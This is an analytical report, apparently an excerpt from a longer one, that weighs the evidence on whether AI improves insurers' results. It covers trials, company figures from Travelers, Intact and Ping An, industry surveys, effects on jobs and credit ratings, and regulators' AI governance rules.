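In a randomised trial in insurance sales, agents with an AI tool sold 14% more premium, though probably to worse risks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial for claims or underwriting. Two large insurers, Intact and Ping An, have put figures on what AI adds to their results, and both come to very roughly one percentage point of premium. The broker and consulting firm WTW found a gap of six points, but this was between insurers that use a lot of analytics and insurers that use less.

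### A trial with 11,000 insurance agents

*Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (Liu, 2024) analyses an experiment at one of China's largest independent insurance agencies. The agency works much like a broker. Its agents post advertising on the social network WeChat, and an app shows them who has responded.

Between August and November 2021, the agency randomly divided about 11,000 agents into two groups. Both groups could see how people had responded to their posts. The treatment group also saw a predictive model's estimate of how likely each person was to buy, shown as a score and a tag (high, middle or low). The model used only data that both groups could see, so the trial measured the value of the prediction rather than of extra data.

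| Average per agent | Effect of seeing the scores | Relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies sold | +0.31 | +11% |
| Premium sold | +276 yuan ($41) | +14% |
| Commission earned | +91 yuan (about $14) | +16% |

Agents who had the scores focused more on the people most likely to buy. Those with less education, less experience or weaker past sales learned the most from the scores. Half the agents had been with the agency for less than a year, so a North American broker with experienced staff might well gain less.

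The amounts are also small. If 5,500 agents had the scores and each sold $41 more, the extra premium was about $225,000 over the whole trial. The agency keeps only part of that, and it has to pay for the model.

The insurers may not have gained. Liu tested for adverse selection, in which people who are more likely to claim buy more cover and the price doesn't fully reflect it. In the control group, customers with more cover did not have noticeably higher claims, after adjusting for factors such as age, product and price. But in the treatment group, 1% more cover was associated with 0.15% to 0.5% more in claims among customers the model had rated as likely or fairly likely to buy.

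The model's scores did not predict claims, so it wasn't simply picking out sick people. Liu's explanation is that agents put less effort into finding out about risk when they knew which customers to target. Consistent with this, they spent a smaller share of their app activity on the pages about customers' health. Liu couldn't rule out that customers with more cover took less care of themselves, or claimed more readily.

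A small rise in claims relative to premium could cancel an insurer's gain. Suppose an insurer receives $100 in premium from agents without the scores, and pays $20 in commission and $60 in claims. It has $20 left for other costs and profit. With the scores, it receives $114 and pays $22.80 in commission. If claims stay at 60% of premium, it has $22.80 left. But if they rise to 62.5%, it has $19.95 left and would have been slightly better off without the extra sales. Liu measured a correlation between cover and claims, not the insurers' loss ratios, so it is unclear whether the extra sales left them better or worse off.

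An agency that measured only sales would have judged the tool a success. That might be correct for the agency, at least until insurers noticed the claims and stopped working with some of its agents.

Something similar may happen in the United States. Liu cites a 2021 study by Gruber and colleagues of software that helped staff recommend private health plans to people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Customers ended up with plans that suited them better, which also put riskier customers in more generous plans.

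### Faster calls, but not more of them

The closest substitutes for a trial in claims handling are studies of call centres. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studies a call centre at a large European financial company that manages money for more than a million customers. The agents answer questions and complaints about complicated financial products, work fairly similar to that of an insurer's call centre.

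The agents' trainers used the AI, but the agents never did. Each agent's trainer used to pick three recorded calls to discuss at the next session. The company then introduced a program that analysed every call, including how long the agent had spoken or put the customer on hold, and the trainers used its reports to decide what to work on. Two of the five teams got this training, one in May 2023 and the other in July, so the researchers could use the staggered start to estimate its effect. They had data on about 150 agents and more than 180,000 calls.

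Calls became about 60 seconds shorter, a fall of 9% to 10%, and customers were if anything slightly more satisfied. Agents did not handle more calls per day on average, because they only answer incoming calls, but they did handle more on the busiest days. At best, the company saved a tenth of its agents' phone time, equivalent to about 15 of its 147 agents.

The estimate is also a bit fragile because the treatment group had only two teams. If one team's trainer happened to improve that summer for some other reason, any resulting gain would look like an effect of the AI.

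New agents' calls became 17% shorter, compared with 7% for longer-serving agents. The average reduction therefore depends on the share of agents who are new. It would be 12% at a call centre where half the agents are new, and 8% where a tenth are.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern among software support agents. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. If this is also true of claims adjusters, an insurer should be more careful about giving such a tool to the people who handle serious injuries than to those who handle bumper repairs, because a small drop in quality matters much more on a $500,000 claim.

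### What three insurers have published

Company figures are weaker evidence than trials because outsiders usually can't check what would have happened without AI. But they cover real insurance operations on a large scale, and some measure costs, not just time.

| Insurer | Published result | Baseline | Did it reach costs or profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelers | A third fewer staff in claims call centres | An unspecified earlier date | Yes, through loss adjustment expense, though not as a separate item |
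| Intact | More than C$200 million a year in benefits from AI | Unspecified | Probably, but the amount is Intact's own estimate |
| Intact | 24% more quotes processed with one underwriting tool | Presumably before the tool | Unclear |
| Ping An | Operating expense ratio about 1 point lower | An unspecified earlier date | Yes, if AI caused the fall |

**Travelers** has the most tangible result because it is measured in headcount, which an insurer knows more reliably than the minutes it saves. Carrier Management reported that the company also planned to close two of its four claims call centres in 2026, so it should save on buildings as well as salaries.

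It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Coverager's *Travelers reports fourth quarter and full year results* attributes the smaller call centres to several efficiencies, including straight-through processing, which doesn't always need AI. The company-wide saving may also be smaller than the fall in call-centre staff suggests, because Travelers has been training call-centre employees for other roles. If 300 people leave a call centre and 150 of them take other jobs at the company, loss adjustment expense falls by 300 salaries but total payroll falls by only 150.

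Travelers expected its expense ratio to stay at around 28.5% in 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Travelers (TRV) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. This is consistent with the savings, since claims department costs count towards the loss ratio. But it suggests that AI had not yet made the rest of the company much cheaper to run, or that Travelers was spending the savings on something else.

Schnitzer also told investors that underlying underwriting income, which excludes catastrophes and changes in the reserves for old claims, was more than four times what it had been ten years earlier. An insurer could quadruple this income, from $1.2 billion to $4.8 billion, by doubling its premium from $20 billion to $40 billion and lowering its underlying combined ratio from 94% to 88%. Higher prices could account for a good part of both changes. Schnitzer described AI as powering the next phase of the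 company's innovation, so even by his account it was not the main reason for the past decade's growth.

**Intact**, a Canadian insurer that also operates in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, reports that its nearly 600 AI models together bring in more than C$200 million in recurring annual benefits, according to Coverager's *Intact scales AI, targets specialty growth*. Insurance Business' *Risk-based pricing and AI will decide P&C winners in climate change era* adds that Intact wants to pass C$500 million by 2030. Machine learning already supports the pricing of more than 90% of its personal insurance and about 60% of its commercial insurance in Canada.

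"Recurring" presumably means that the same benefit counts again every year. For example, a pricing model that had saved C$10 million a year since 2020 would add C$10 million to the total for 2025, but it would not make profit higher in 2025 than in 2024. Intact's profit is therefore unlikely to jump by C$200 million in any one year.

The total also depends heavily on what Intact compares its models with. A machine-learning pricing model may be much better than charging everyone the same price but only slightly better than a generalized linear model.

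Quartr's *Intact Financial (IFC) NBF’s 24th Annual Financial Services Conference summary* reports, near its figures on AI, that Intact's Canadian combined ratio was 8 points better than its peers'. The C$200 million attributed to AI is too small to explain that difference. It would equal 8 points only if Intact's Canadian premium were C$2.5 billion, and the actual premium is several times higher. On C$20 billion in premium, which is closer to the size of the whole company, C$200 million is one point.

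One point is still worth a lot of money, but an ordinary bad quarter for claims can hide it. In the second quarter of 2026, Intact's combined ratio of 94.9% included 4 points from unusually high catastrophe and large losses, according to the company's results on Stockwatch.

Intact processed 24% more quotes with Underwriting Advisor, a generative AI tool that also filled in 56% of the data fields automatically. The increase is useful if Intact used to turn brokers away or answer them too late. If it was already quoting on nearly everything it wanted, the extra quotes may mostly be for business it won't win or shouldn't want. The number of policies sold and the later claims on them would show which is the case.

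Ping An, China's second-largest P&C insurer, is the example in Moody's 2025 survey of Asia-Pacific insurers. The company's operating expense ratio fell by about 1 percentage point, according to Insurance News' *Motor insurers take lead on AI, study shows*. Moody's attributed the fall to AI, which the company uses throughout its car insurance business to help produce marketing content, advise customers before they buy, underwrite and issue policies, and assess and settle claims.

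Ping An's result is the only one of these that is an accounting ratio. One percentage point is worth $10 million a year for every $1 billion in annual premium. If Ping An counts its AI spending as an operating expense, the one-point gain is already net of that spending.

But the ratio would also have fallen if Ping An's premium had grown faster than its costs. AI might have helped bring in extra premium, or the insurer might have raised its prices. The attribution also covers so many uses that another insurer couldn't tell which to copy.

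### Do insurers with better analytics make more money?

WTW's 2026 survey found the largest financial difference. P&C insurers that used more sophisticated analytics had combined ratios 6 points lower than slower adopters between 2022 and 2024, and their premium grew 3 points faster. Senior executives in analytics, actuarial and strategy roles answered for 59 insurers in the United States and Canada, according to WTW's press release, which Insurance-Canada.ca carried as *Insurers using advanced analytics and AI report strong returns on investment* (2026).

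The six points are a difference between two groups of insurers, not a return on investment, which is what the headline is about. WTW sells analytics software and advice to insurers, so it benefits if they believe analytics caused the difference.

The difference itself may well be real. The problem is that better analytics is only one of several possible causes.

*The leaders were different companies to begin with.* WTW's *Advanced analytics* (2026) divides respondents into "Leaders" and "Learners" and notes that the leaders are larger. Size lowers the expense ratio even without AI. An insurer with $200 million in premium might spend $12 million, or 6% of premium, on its head office and computer systems, while one with $2 billion might spend $40 million, or 2%. This 4-point gap could exist even if both companies used identical models.

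The leaders were probably also better run, partly because WTW's definition of a leader includes modern data systems and "stronger culture and governance". An insurer with those strengths is likely also good at negotiating with repair shops and turning down bad risks. Profitable insurers can also more easily afford data scientists, so some of the link between analytics and profit may come from profits funding analytics.

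*They sold different kinds of insurance.* Insurance Journal reported that analytics is more common in personal than in specialty insurance. Suppose analytics has no effect, and every insurer has a combined ratio of 94% in one line of business and 104% in another. If the leaders have 80% of their premium in the better line and the learners have 20%, their overall ratios are 96% and 102%, so the mix of business alone produces the whole six-point gap.

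The bias could also go the other way. American car and home insurers did poorly in 2022 and 2023, so leaders that sell a lot of personal insurance may have done well despite this. In that case, the gap between similar insurers would be more than six points. WTW could settle this by comparing insurers of about the same size within each line of business.

*Much of the analytics is old.* WTW's definition of advanced analytics covers predictive modelling, simulation and data engineering as well as AI. Nearly 80% of the insurers used risk pricing models such as generalized linear models, according to *WTW Survey Highlights Growing AI and Analytics Adoption by Insurers* (2026). Only 16% used AI to support human underwriters. More than half had started using large language models and generative AI, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, near the end of the first of the three years.

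The survey's timing makes this worse. WTW published it in March 2026, and respondents presumably described the tools they had around then, but the financial results are from 2022 to 2024. An insurer could count as a leader partly because of a generative AI tool it introduced in 2025, which can't have improved those earlier results.

*The sample is small.* Suppose that half of the 59 insurers were leaders and that the standard deviation of three-year combined ratios across insurers was about 10 points. The margin of error on the gap would be about plus or minus 5 points, so the true difference could be from 1 to 11 points. If only 15 insurers were leaders, the margin would be almost 6 points.

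Underwriting results also swung unusually widely in those years. US P&C insurers lost $22 billion on underwriting in 2023 and made $23 billion in 2024, according to Verisk's *Limited catastrophe impacts supported P&C underwriting profitability*. An insurer that got its price increases approved a year before its competitors would have had a much better three-year average.

There is still a good argument that analytics could make a large difference. In a simple example, half of all drivers cost $600 a year in claims and the other half cost $1,000. Insurer A can tell them apart and charges each group its cost plus $100. Insurer B can't, and charges everyone $900. The lower-cost drivers go to A for $700. The others would pay $1,100 at A, so they go to B, which loses $100 on each of them before running costs. Insurers have competed like this for decades, and it could easily create a gap of several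 points between the best and worst insurers.

But this is an argument for pricing models, most of which are much older than generative AI, and it means that part of the leaders' advantage comes at the learners' expense. If B bought an equally good model, it would stop losing money on the riskier drivers, and A would have to compete for the careful ones. The gap between them would shrink or disappear, so the industry as a whole can't gain six points by having every insurer become a leader.

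Intact, which uses machine learning to price almost all of its personal insurance in Canada, estimates that its nearly 600 models are worth about one point in total. If analytics explained the whole six-point gap, a typical leader would be gaining several times as much from it as Intact reports. It seems more likely that most of the gap has other causes, although the two figures may not be directly comparable, because WTW compares leaders with less advanced insurers and Intact may be comparing itself with its own earlier models.

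### What executives think

More executives report gains from AI than publish them. In Moody's Asia-Pacific survey of 21 organisations, 81% (17) said AI had improved efficiency or productivity and 57% (12) said it had improved customers' experience, according to Asia Insurance Review (2025). Most of the Chinese insurers also said AI had helped them increase revenue. North American insurers were more cautious about sales in AM Best's survey, where far more reported improved productivity than improved premium growth.

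Canadian brokers have become more positive about AI. The Insurance Institute of Canada reported that in a 2026 survey by the magazine Canadian Underwriter, 35% of brokers rated the benefits of AI investments or actions highly, up from 24% in 2025 and 17% in 2024. In the same survey, 75% said they had not invested in AI. If the same brokers answered both questions, at least 10% rated the benefits highly without having invested in AI.

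They may have been using free chatbots, which the rating question would have covered. In that case, even a small benefit would be worthwhile, because they would have spent no money, only time writing prompts and checking the answers. Some may also have been rating what they expect from AI, or what insurers' tools do for them.

The broadest survey is McKinsey's, which covers all industries. Tinkoff and colleagues questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026 and found that 37% credited AI with some improvement in their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, roughly operating profit). The year before, the share was 39%, and most of those respondents put the effect at less than 5% of EBIT, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. The two-point difference could be chance. About 6% of respondents in 2026 said that AI had a significant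 effect and accounted for at least 5% of EBIT, about the same as before.

The share of organisations scaling AI rose from 38% to 44% over the same period, but the share of respondents who saw an effect on their organisation's profit did not increase. Most respondents (80%) said that AI had made them personally more productive.

Unrealised time savings could explain much of this. So could the cost of AI, which about a fifth of respondents said was limiting their use of it. Even when AI cuts costs, profit can stay flat because competing insurers may all pass the savings on to customers in lower prices. This could easily happen in car insurance, where customers can compare prices in a few minutes.

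Savings were about as common within departments as across whole companies. Among respondents whose organisations used AI in service operations, which include customer service, 38% reported lower costs there, and most of those reported a reduction of 10% or less. A 10% saving in a department that accounts for 5% of a company's costs lowers total costs by only 0.5%, which a chief financial officer might not notice.

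The 37% is still based on opinion rather than measurement. More than a quarter of the AI users who answered were mid-level managers or employees without a management role, and many of them would have known little about how AI affected operating profit. The survey is even less informative about insurers. Only about 44 respondents worked in insurance, so a result for them alone would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

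## Who already relies on gains that have not been measured?

Boards rely on unmeasured gains when they raise AI budgets. Employees depend on them too when their employers cut jobs or stop hiring because of a forecast. Creditors rely on the gains much less, because the agencies that rate insurers expect modest benefits from AI and focus at least as much on its risks.

### Budgets

In KPMG's survey of insurance executives, 90% reported that their company's AI budget had risen somewhat or significantly in a year. In the same survey, 59% were confident that their company was a leader in AI adoption among its peers, a share too large for all of them to be right. At least 31% (90% − 59%) reported a bigger budget without being confident that they were ahead. Companies therefore seem to be spending more on AI whether or not they are confident that they are ahead.

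The survey doesn't show how much budgets rose, and "somewhat" could mean a 3% rise. KPMG also sells AI advice to insurers, so it benefits if boards read that nearly everyone else is spending more.

More than four in five insurers spend at least $5 million a year on AI, and 14% spend more than $50 million, according to a study by Simplifai, a company that sells AI agents, reported by CIO Dive. The study probably did not include small insurers. For an insurer with $1 billion in premium, $5 million is half a point on the combined ratio. To break even, the insurer has to use AI to cut its other costs by the same half point, which is about half of what Intact and Ping An seem to have gained.

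*Insurance AI spend soars as measurable returns stay out of reach* (Sanjose, November 2026) reported that heavy investment had yet to improve insurers' company-wide performance. The article's summary gives no amounts and doesn't name a study, but BCG, which forecast the tripling of AI spending in 2026, also found that just 38% of P&C insurers were generating value at scale from AI in their core work.

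A worthwhile tool may barely change an insurer's overall performance. The claim summariser in the earlier example earned 33% on its cost but improved the combined ratio by only 0.05 points, so an insurer would need twenty equally good tools to gain one point. The lack of a company-wide effect is therefore weak evidence against any particular tool, but stronger evidence against a board's decision to triple spending because it expected such an effect.

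Recamara's *Insurers rate themselves AI leaders but none has rebuilt distribution around it* (2026) reports that KPMG research from September found AI spending still focused on cutting back-office costs, not on the parts of the business that deal with brokers. Beinsure's *Why Insurers Are Still Struggling to Turn AI into Real Transformation* (2026), which appeared at the same time and may describe the same research, reports that AI investment often remains tied to existing processes.

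A board that has never measured a return on AI has good reason to start with back-office work, because an insurer can time that work before and after it introduces AI. But the savings may be too small. *Soft market will punish carriers whose AI strategy stopped at cost-cutting* (Lisay, 2026) reports that SAS and the consulting firm West Monroe both warned that AI strategies focused on cost-cutting will fall short in 2027 as insurance prices drop.

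The arithmetic supports them. Take the insurer with $100 million in premium and a combined ratio of 97%. Suppose that it has to cut its prices by 5% and keeps all its customers. Claims and claims handling still cost $70 million. Commission falls from $15 million to $14.25 million along with the premium, and other running costs stay at $12 million:

combined ratio = (70 + 14.25 + 12) / 95 = 101.3%

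The insurer has to save $4.1 million to get back to 97%. That is about a third of its $12 million in other running costs, or about a fifth of the combined total if it can also save on the $8 million it spends handling claims. A one-point saving like Ping An's would cover less than a quarter of the gap.

West Monroe and SAS also sell services to insurers that want to do more than cut costs. Using AI to grow is risky when prices are falling, because the insurer that wins the most customers may be the one that charges too little. In the Chinese sales trial, agents with the AI tool sold more premium, but probably to riskier customers.

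### Jobs

Insurance Business reported that carriers and brokers were citing AI when they cut jobs by October 2026. A company might do this because AI has taken over the work or because managers expect it to. It might also be cutting jobs because growth has slowed, but prefer to tell investors that AI is the reason.

Travelers is the clearest case of a completed staff reduction. By January 2026 it had a third fewer staff in its claims call centres, though outsiders can't tell how much of that is due to AI. It also planned to close two of its four centres but had not yet done so.

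Brokers have reasons besides AI to cut jobs. Moody's found that organic growth (growth without acquisitions) at brokers with investment-grade ratings had slowed to about 3% or 4%, from high single digits between 2021 and 2024 (Mixides, 2026, *AI and tech investment to drive next phase of growth*). Many brokers are also still integrating firms they bought, and a merged broker needs one payroll department instead of two.

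Job cuts are easier to explain when we know which jobs went and whether the workload stayed the same. If a claims department handles the same 200,000 claims with 40 fewer adjusters and doesn't send more work to outside firms, something has replaced those adjusters. A broker that cuts 5% of the staff in every department is more likely to be reducing costs generally. The finance executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed across all industries put AI's effect on employment in 2025 at about zero, so AI was probably not yet a large cause of job losses overall.

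Cutting jobs based on a forecast can leave an insurer with too few staff. The earlier summariser saved 400 adjusters the equivalent of 18 or 19 full-time jobs. If the insurer had believed a forecast of 20% and cut 80 jobs before the launch, the remaining 320 adjusters would have had to do the work of about 381, or 19% more each. Customers would probably have waited longer for their money, and hurried adjusters might have overpaid claims. The accounts would have shown the lower payroll immediately, but the insurer might never have noticed the overpayments.

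The insurer could have measured the gains first. If a tenth of its adjusters leave in a typical year, it could have cut the 18 or 19 jobs in about six months by not replacing those who left.

Employees can lose their jobs even when the company gains nothing. McKinsey found that labour productivity in claims, servicing and policy issuance had risen by 14% in P&C insurance and 24% in life insurance, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Could Break Insurance's Two-Decade Growth Stalemate, McKinsey Says*. Higher IT costs, compliance work and the complexity of adding digital tools to old systems offset those gains. With 14% higher productivity, the same work takes about 12% fewer people (1 − 1/1.14), so an insurer could have cut those jobs and spent all the savings on IT.

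Forecasts also affect people who haven't lost a job. *AM Best survey finds rapid AI uptake in insurance sector* (Mixides, 2026) reports that almost 60% of surveyed firms expected AI to materially reshape their business models within one to three years, but only 13% were very confident that they could measure its return. Someone deciding whether to train as a claims adjuster has little to go on except forecasts like these.

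Senior staff have more reason to feel safe, because AM Best's respondents thought that AI could not yet fully replicate roles that require judgment, critical thinking and accountability. In KPMG's survey, 45% of insurers had adopted a philosophy of "empowering" employees to use AI, with training and support, but this does not commit them to keeping anyone. Junior staff develop judgment partly by doing the routine work that AI now does. An insurer that stops hiring trainees might not notice the damage for ten years, when it runs short of experienced underwriters.

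### How AI could change a credit rating

An insurer owes money to its bondholders, and to its policyholders when they have claims, so both groups have an interest in its credit rating.

The simplest way AI could help an insurer is by cutting costs, which would leave more money to absorb losses. But the insurer first has to pay for the technology, data and specialist staff. *AI expected to deliver gradual benefits and new risks* (Mixides, 2026) reports that Moody's also expects many insurers to run AI alongside their existing systems before they see the full savings. AI could therefore reduce an insurer's profits for a year or two even if it eventually works well.

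Competition may then take away some of the savings. Moody's expects this particularly in car insurance, where customers can easily switch. Suppose most car insurers save 2 points with AI and pass on 1.5 points in lower prices. They gain half a point, while a competitor without AI has to match the lower prices and loses 1.5 points. AI could hurt the ratings of insurers that don't use it without doing much for the ratings of those that do.

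Moody's thinks large insurers will benefit from their money and data, and small ones from having fewer old systems. Mid-sized insurers may have the hardest time because their operations are more complicated than those of small insurers and they have fewer resources than large ones.

A faulty AI model can also repeat the same error on every claim, whereas adjusters make different errors on different claims. If the model underpays 200,000 claims by $50 each, the insurer owes its customers $10 million, before any penalties or legal costs. Moody's warned that such failures could draw more attention from regulators and consumers when they affect many policyholders.

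Finally, insurers may come to depend on a small number of AI and cloud providers. If one of them has an outage in the week after a hurricane, several insurers could be unable to process claims at the same time. A provider could also raise its prices once an insurer has rebuilt its claims department around the provider's model.

### What the rating agencies think

Moody's expects AI to have a small effect on insurers. In May 2026 Brandan Holmes, a senior credit officer there, predicted that the impact would be gradual and "credit-neutral to positive", according to Insurance Post's *Moody's predicts slow and uneven AI impact for insurers*. He was speaking at a briefing where Moody's discussed its European outlook, so he may not have had North America mainly in mind.

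Moody's global report of 28 July described the measurable gains so far as modest. According to *Retail P&C most vulnerable to AI disruption within insurance sector* (Musselwhite, 2026), the report also stressed that AI creates new vulnerabilities faster than it reduces existing ones. This fits awkwardly with the "neutral to positive" assessment, but both could be true if the savings arrive every year and the worst failures, such as a major data breach, are rare. An insurer's results in an ordinary year would then make its AI look better than it is.

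Moody's expects faster change in retail P&C distribution, which means selling fairly standard cover to individuals and small firms. It considered this the most exposed of the financial business lines it examined, because the work is routine, the volumes are high and the products are much alike. Customers will increasingly be able to compare products and assess their own risks without a broker. Recamara (2026), in *Moody's*, reported that in Moody's main scenario most firms have 12 to 18 months to adapt, which is between July 2027 and January 2028 counting from the report's publication.

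In early June, Moody's did not consider AI a significant threat to the core role of major brokers. The two views are compatible because major brokers mostly advise medium-sized and large businesses with complex needs, while AI is a greater threat to local agencies that sell mainly car insurance.

Lenders have a lot of money in this business. The brokers that Moody's rates owed about $162 billion in May 2026. It expected median debt of around 3 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) at brokers with investment-grade ratings, and 6.5 to 7.5 times at those with weaker, speculative-grade ratings. Suppose that two brokers each have $300 million in revenue and $100 million in EBITDA, and that one owes $300 million and the other $700 million:

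| | EBITDA | Debt of $300 million | Debt of $700 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 million | 3.0 times | 7.0 times |
| AI cuts running costs by 5% | $110 million | 2.7 times | 6.4 times |
| AI cuts commission income by 5% | $85 million | 3.5 times | 8.2 times |
| Both | $95 million | 3.2 times | 7.4 times |

A percentage change in revenue matters more than the same percentage change in costs, because revenue is larger. A broker could therefore get everything it hoped for from its own AI and still find its debt harder to service if its revenue fell.

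Moody's forecast for brokers doesn't depend much on AI. It expected broadly stable margins in 2026, with many firms reinvesting their gains, and its outlook for the next 12 to 18 months was stable. But a bank that lends a broker 7 times EBITDA because the business plan includes a 5% saving from AI is relying on a gain that nobody has measured.

S&P Global Ratings puts more weight on governance, which it expects to separate winning insurers from laggards (Recamara, 2026, *AI governance will separate winning insurers from laggards*). The agency also surveyed some of the reinsurers it rates and found that 78% had AI governance frameworks and the other 22% were developing them (S&P Global Ratings, 2026, *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026*). All named the lack of transparency in AI decisions as one of the most significant risks, and 75% named false information from AI. S&P drew this small sample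 from a group of 20 reinsurers, so the 78% must be either 7 of 9 or 14 of 18.

S&P did not cite AI as a reason for any of the eight rating actions it listed for reinsurers from August 2025 to July 2026. Its reasons included stronger capital, better earnings and less exposure to natural catastrophes. The omission makes sense because S&P expected falling prices to add 2 to 4 points to P&C reinsurers' combined ratios over 2026 and 2027, more than any gain that Intact or Ping An has reported from AI.

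Morningstar DBRS, another rating agency, seems to have moved further towards governance. In July 2025, its *Insurance Companies Increasingly Look to AI* considered AI's risks mainly under two parts of the agency's analysis, an insurer's franchise (roughly, the strength of its market position) and its risk profile. By December 2026 the agency was treating AI governance as the central credit issue for insurers and reinsurers, according to Bolivar's *AI laggards face higher costs, slower claims* (2026). "Central" probably means central among the issues that AI raises, since AI governance seems unlikely to matter more than having enough capital to survive a hurricane.

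Governance is also easier for a rating agency to check than returns are. An analyst can ask who approved a model and what happens when it fails, but can't verify a return that the insurer has never calculated. However, an insurer may have a written framework that it mostly doesn't follow. Few of Grant Thornton's insurance respondents were very confident of passing an independent review of their AI controls. Good controls also don't show that AI produces a return, because an insurer can carefully supervise a tool that brings no benefit.

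The agencies' warnings about laggards assume that the gains are real. According to Bolivar's headline, laggards face higher costs and slower claims. KBRA, a smaller agency, expected in *AI in Insurance* (2025) that the benefits could quickly become "table stakes", the minimum needed to compete. An insurer can fall behind only if AI gives its competitors an advantage, and there is little measured evidence of that yet outside pricing.

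### Should insurers invest before the returns are proved?

The usual argument for investing early is that insurers leading in AI are doing better. Risk & Insurance's *Most P&C Insurers Stuck in AI Pilot Mode* (2026) reports that the top tenth of insurers in Capgemini's survey had higher revenue growth and larger share price gains than their peers. McKinsey found that AI leaders had earned shareholders six times as much as the insurers it compared them with.

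This is weak evidence, for the same reasons as WTW's six-point gap. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, so if investors bid up the shares of insurers that talk about AI, the higher return partly measures optimism about AI. "Six times" may also sound larger than it is, since it could mean 12% a year compared with 2%.

A better argument is that preparation takes years. Moody's thinks that brokers which have standardised their data and integrated information from the firms they bought are best placed to use AI. BCG argues that AI won't deliver real value inside processes designed for people, so insurers have to redesign underwriting and claims first. An insurer that waits until the returns are certain to start this work will be late, and clean data is useful even if the returns from AI are disappointing.

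In AM Best's survey, 53% of respondents described themselves as cautious pacesetters rather than first movers. Insurance Journal's article on the survey defended this as sensible for a regulated industry with old systems and a duty to its policyholders. An insurer that waits can see which tools worked for others, and it may not lose much if competition forces early adopters to pass their savings on to customers. Early spending has also often disappointed. In Capgemini's survey, only 40% of P&C leaders said AI was meeting their expectations, which had been low to begin with.

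A trial is usually a good compromise, depending on the cost of delay. Suppose that rolling out an AI system everywhere costs $10 million and is equally likely to bring in $16 million or $4 million. On average the insurer breaks even. Alternatively, it could spend $1 million on a year-long trial and go ahead only if the system works. If the delay costs it d million dollars in lost benefits, the trial is worth on average

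0.5 × (6 − d) − 1

million dollars. With a delay cost of $2 million this comes to +$1 million, so the trial is better than an immediate rollout. With a delay cost of $5 million it is −$0.5 million, and the insurer should either go ahead immediately or leave the system alone. The two options are equal at $4 million.

An insurer that delays a claim summariser loses only the time its adjusters would have saved. Delaying a system that gives brokers faster quotes could do far more harm, because brokers may take their business to a faster insurer and not come back. Boards therefore have the least reason to hurry in the back office, where KPMG found that most of the attention goes.

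A forecast is often reason enough to buy a tool, but cutting jobs or borrowing needs much better evidence because those decisions are also harder to reverse. An insurer can cancel most software within a year or so, but it can't easily rehire adjusters with twenty years of experience, and a broker can't return borrowed money it has already spent on an acquisition.

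## What do regulators require insurers to measure?

North American insurance regulators want insurers to show that their AI treats customers lawfully and stays under control. None of the main rules requires insurers to show that their AI makes money. An insurer could therefore have complete regulatory records and still be one of the firms that don't consistently track returns, though some of those records would help it start tracking them.

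### Who has to do what

US states regulate insurance, and the NAIC can only recommend rules to them. It addressed its model bulletin on AI (NAIC, 2023) to all insurers licensed in a state that adopts it. The bulletin reminds insurers that a decision affecting consumers must comply with existing insurance law even if AI made or supported it. The bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation (InsuranceNewsNet, *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*), so it mostly explains how regulators interpret existing law.

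By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance, which leaves 22 states with neither.

| Rule | Who it covers | What insurers have to keep or do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Insurers licensed in an adopting state | A written programme for governing AI, with records of models, testing and suppliers | Each state's adoption date, starting with Alaska on 1 February 2024 |
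| NAIC examination tool | Insurers that a state chooses to question | An inventory of models, and details of the high-risk ones and their data | Pilot in 12 states from March 2026 |
| Colorado's regulation | Life insurers at first, now also car and health insurers | An inventory, tests for unfair discrimination and regular reports to the state | 13 November 2023, extended on 15 October 2025 |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated insurers and banks | An inventory, a risk rating for each model, independent review and monitoring | 1 May 2027 |

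Colorado's rules were already more prescriptive than the bulletin in March 2024, according to InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers* (2024). The rules apply to outside data about consumers, such as credit scores and shopping habits, and to the models that use it, so they may not apply to a model that relies only on an insurer's own claims records.

Colorado also has the clearest definition of unfairness. Under its 2021 law, a model discriminates unfairly if its use correlates with a characteristic such as race, sex or disability and leaves people with that characteristic worse off by more than the insurance risk justifies. The NAIC's bulletin intentionally has no formal definition of bias or harm and refers instead to "adverse consumer outcomes", as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* reports. These are outcomes that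 break existing insurance rules, so a difference between groups counts only if it breaks those rules.

Guideline E-23 comes from Canada's federal financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. It mainly addresses model risk, the chance that an institution suffers losses or other damage because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The guideline applies to old statistical models as well as AI, and it requires stricter checks for riskier models. It does not cover Canadian insurers regulated only by a province.

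None of these rules is aimed at brokers, although Moody's surveyed brokers together with insurers. A broker might still have to provide records if it handles underwriting or claims for an insurer, because the insurer is responsible for AI that other firms use on its behalf.

### The NAIC's examination tool

The bulletin doesn't tell examiners exactly what to ask, so the NAIC has been developing a set of questionnaires, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) contains the fifth draft, from the end of August:

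- Exhibit A counts the AI systems in use in each area of work, such as marketing, claims and reinsurance.
- Exhibit B covers the insurer's programme for governing AI, including the board's role.
- Exhibit C has 15 questions about each high-risk model in production.
- Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, from aerial images to voice analysis, and asks which ones a model uses and who supplied them.

Examiners can stop after Exhibit A if an insurer uses little AI or only low-risk AI. The insurer sets its own criteria for "high-risk", so it has some room to keep a model out of Exhibit C, but examiners can ask how it assessed the risk.

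The pilot states used the questionnaires in examinations of insurers' treatment of customers, in financial examinations, and in more general inquiries, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Four of the 12 states were not on the May list of states that had adopted the bulletin: California and Colorado, which have their own rules or guidance, and Florida and Louisiana, which have neither. The NAIC planned to consider adopting a final version of the questionnaires at its November meeting.

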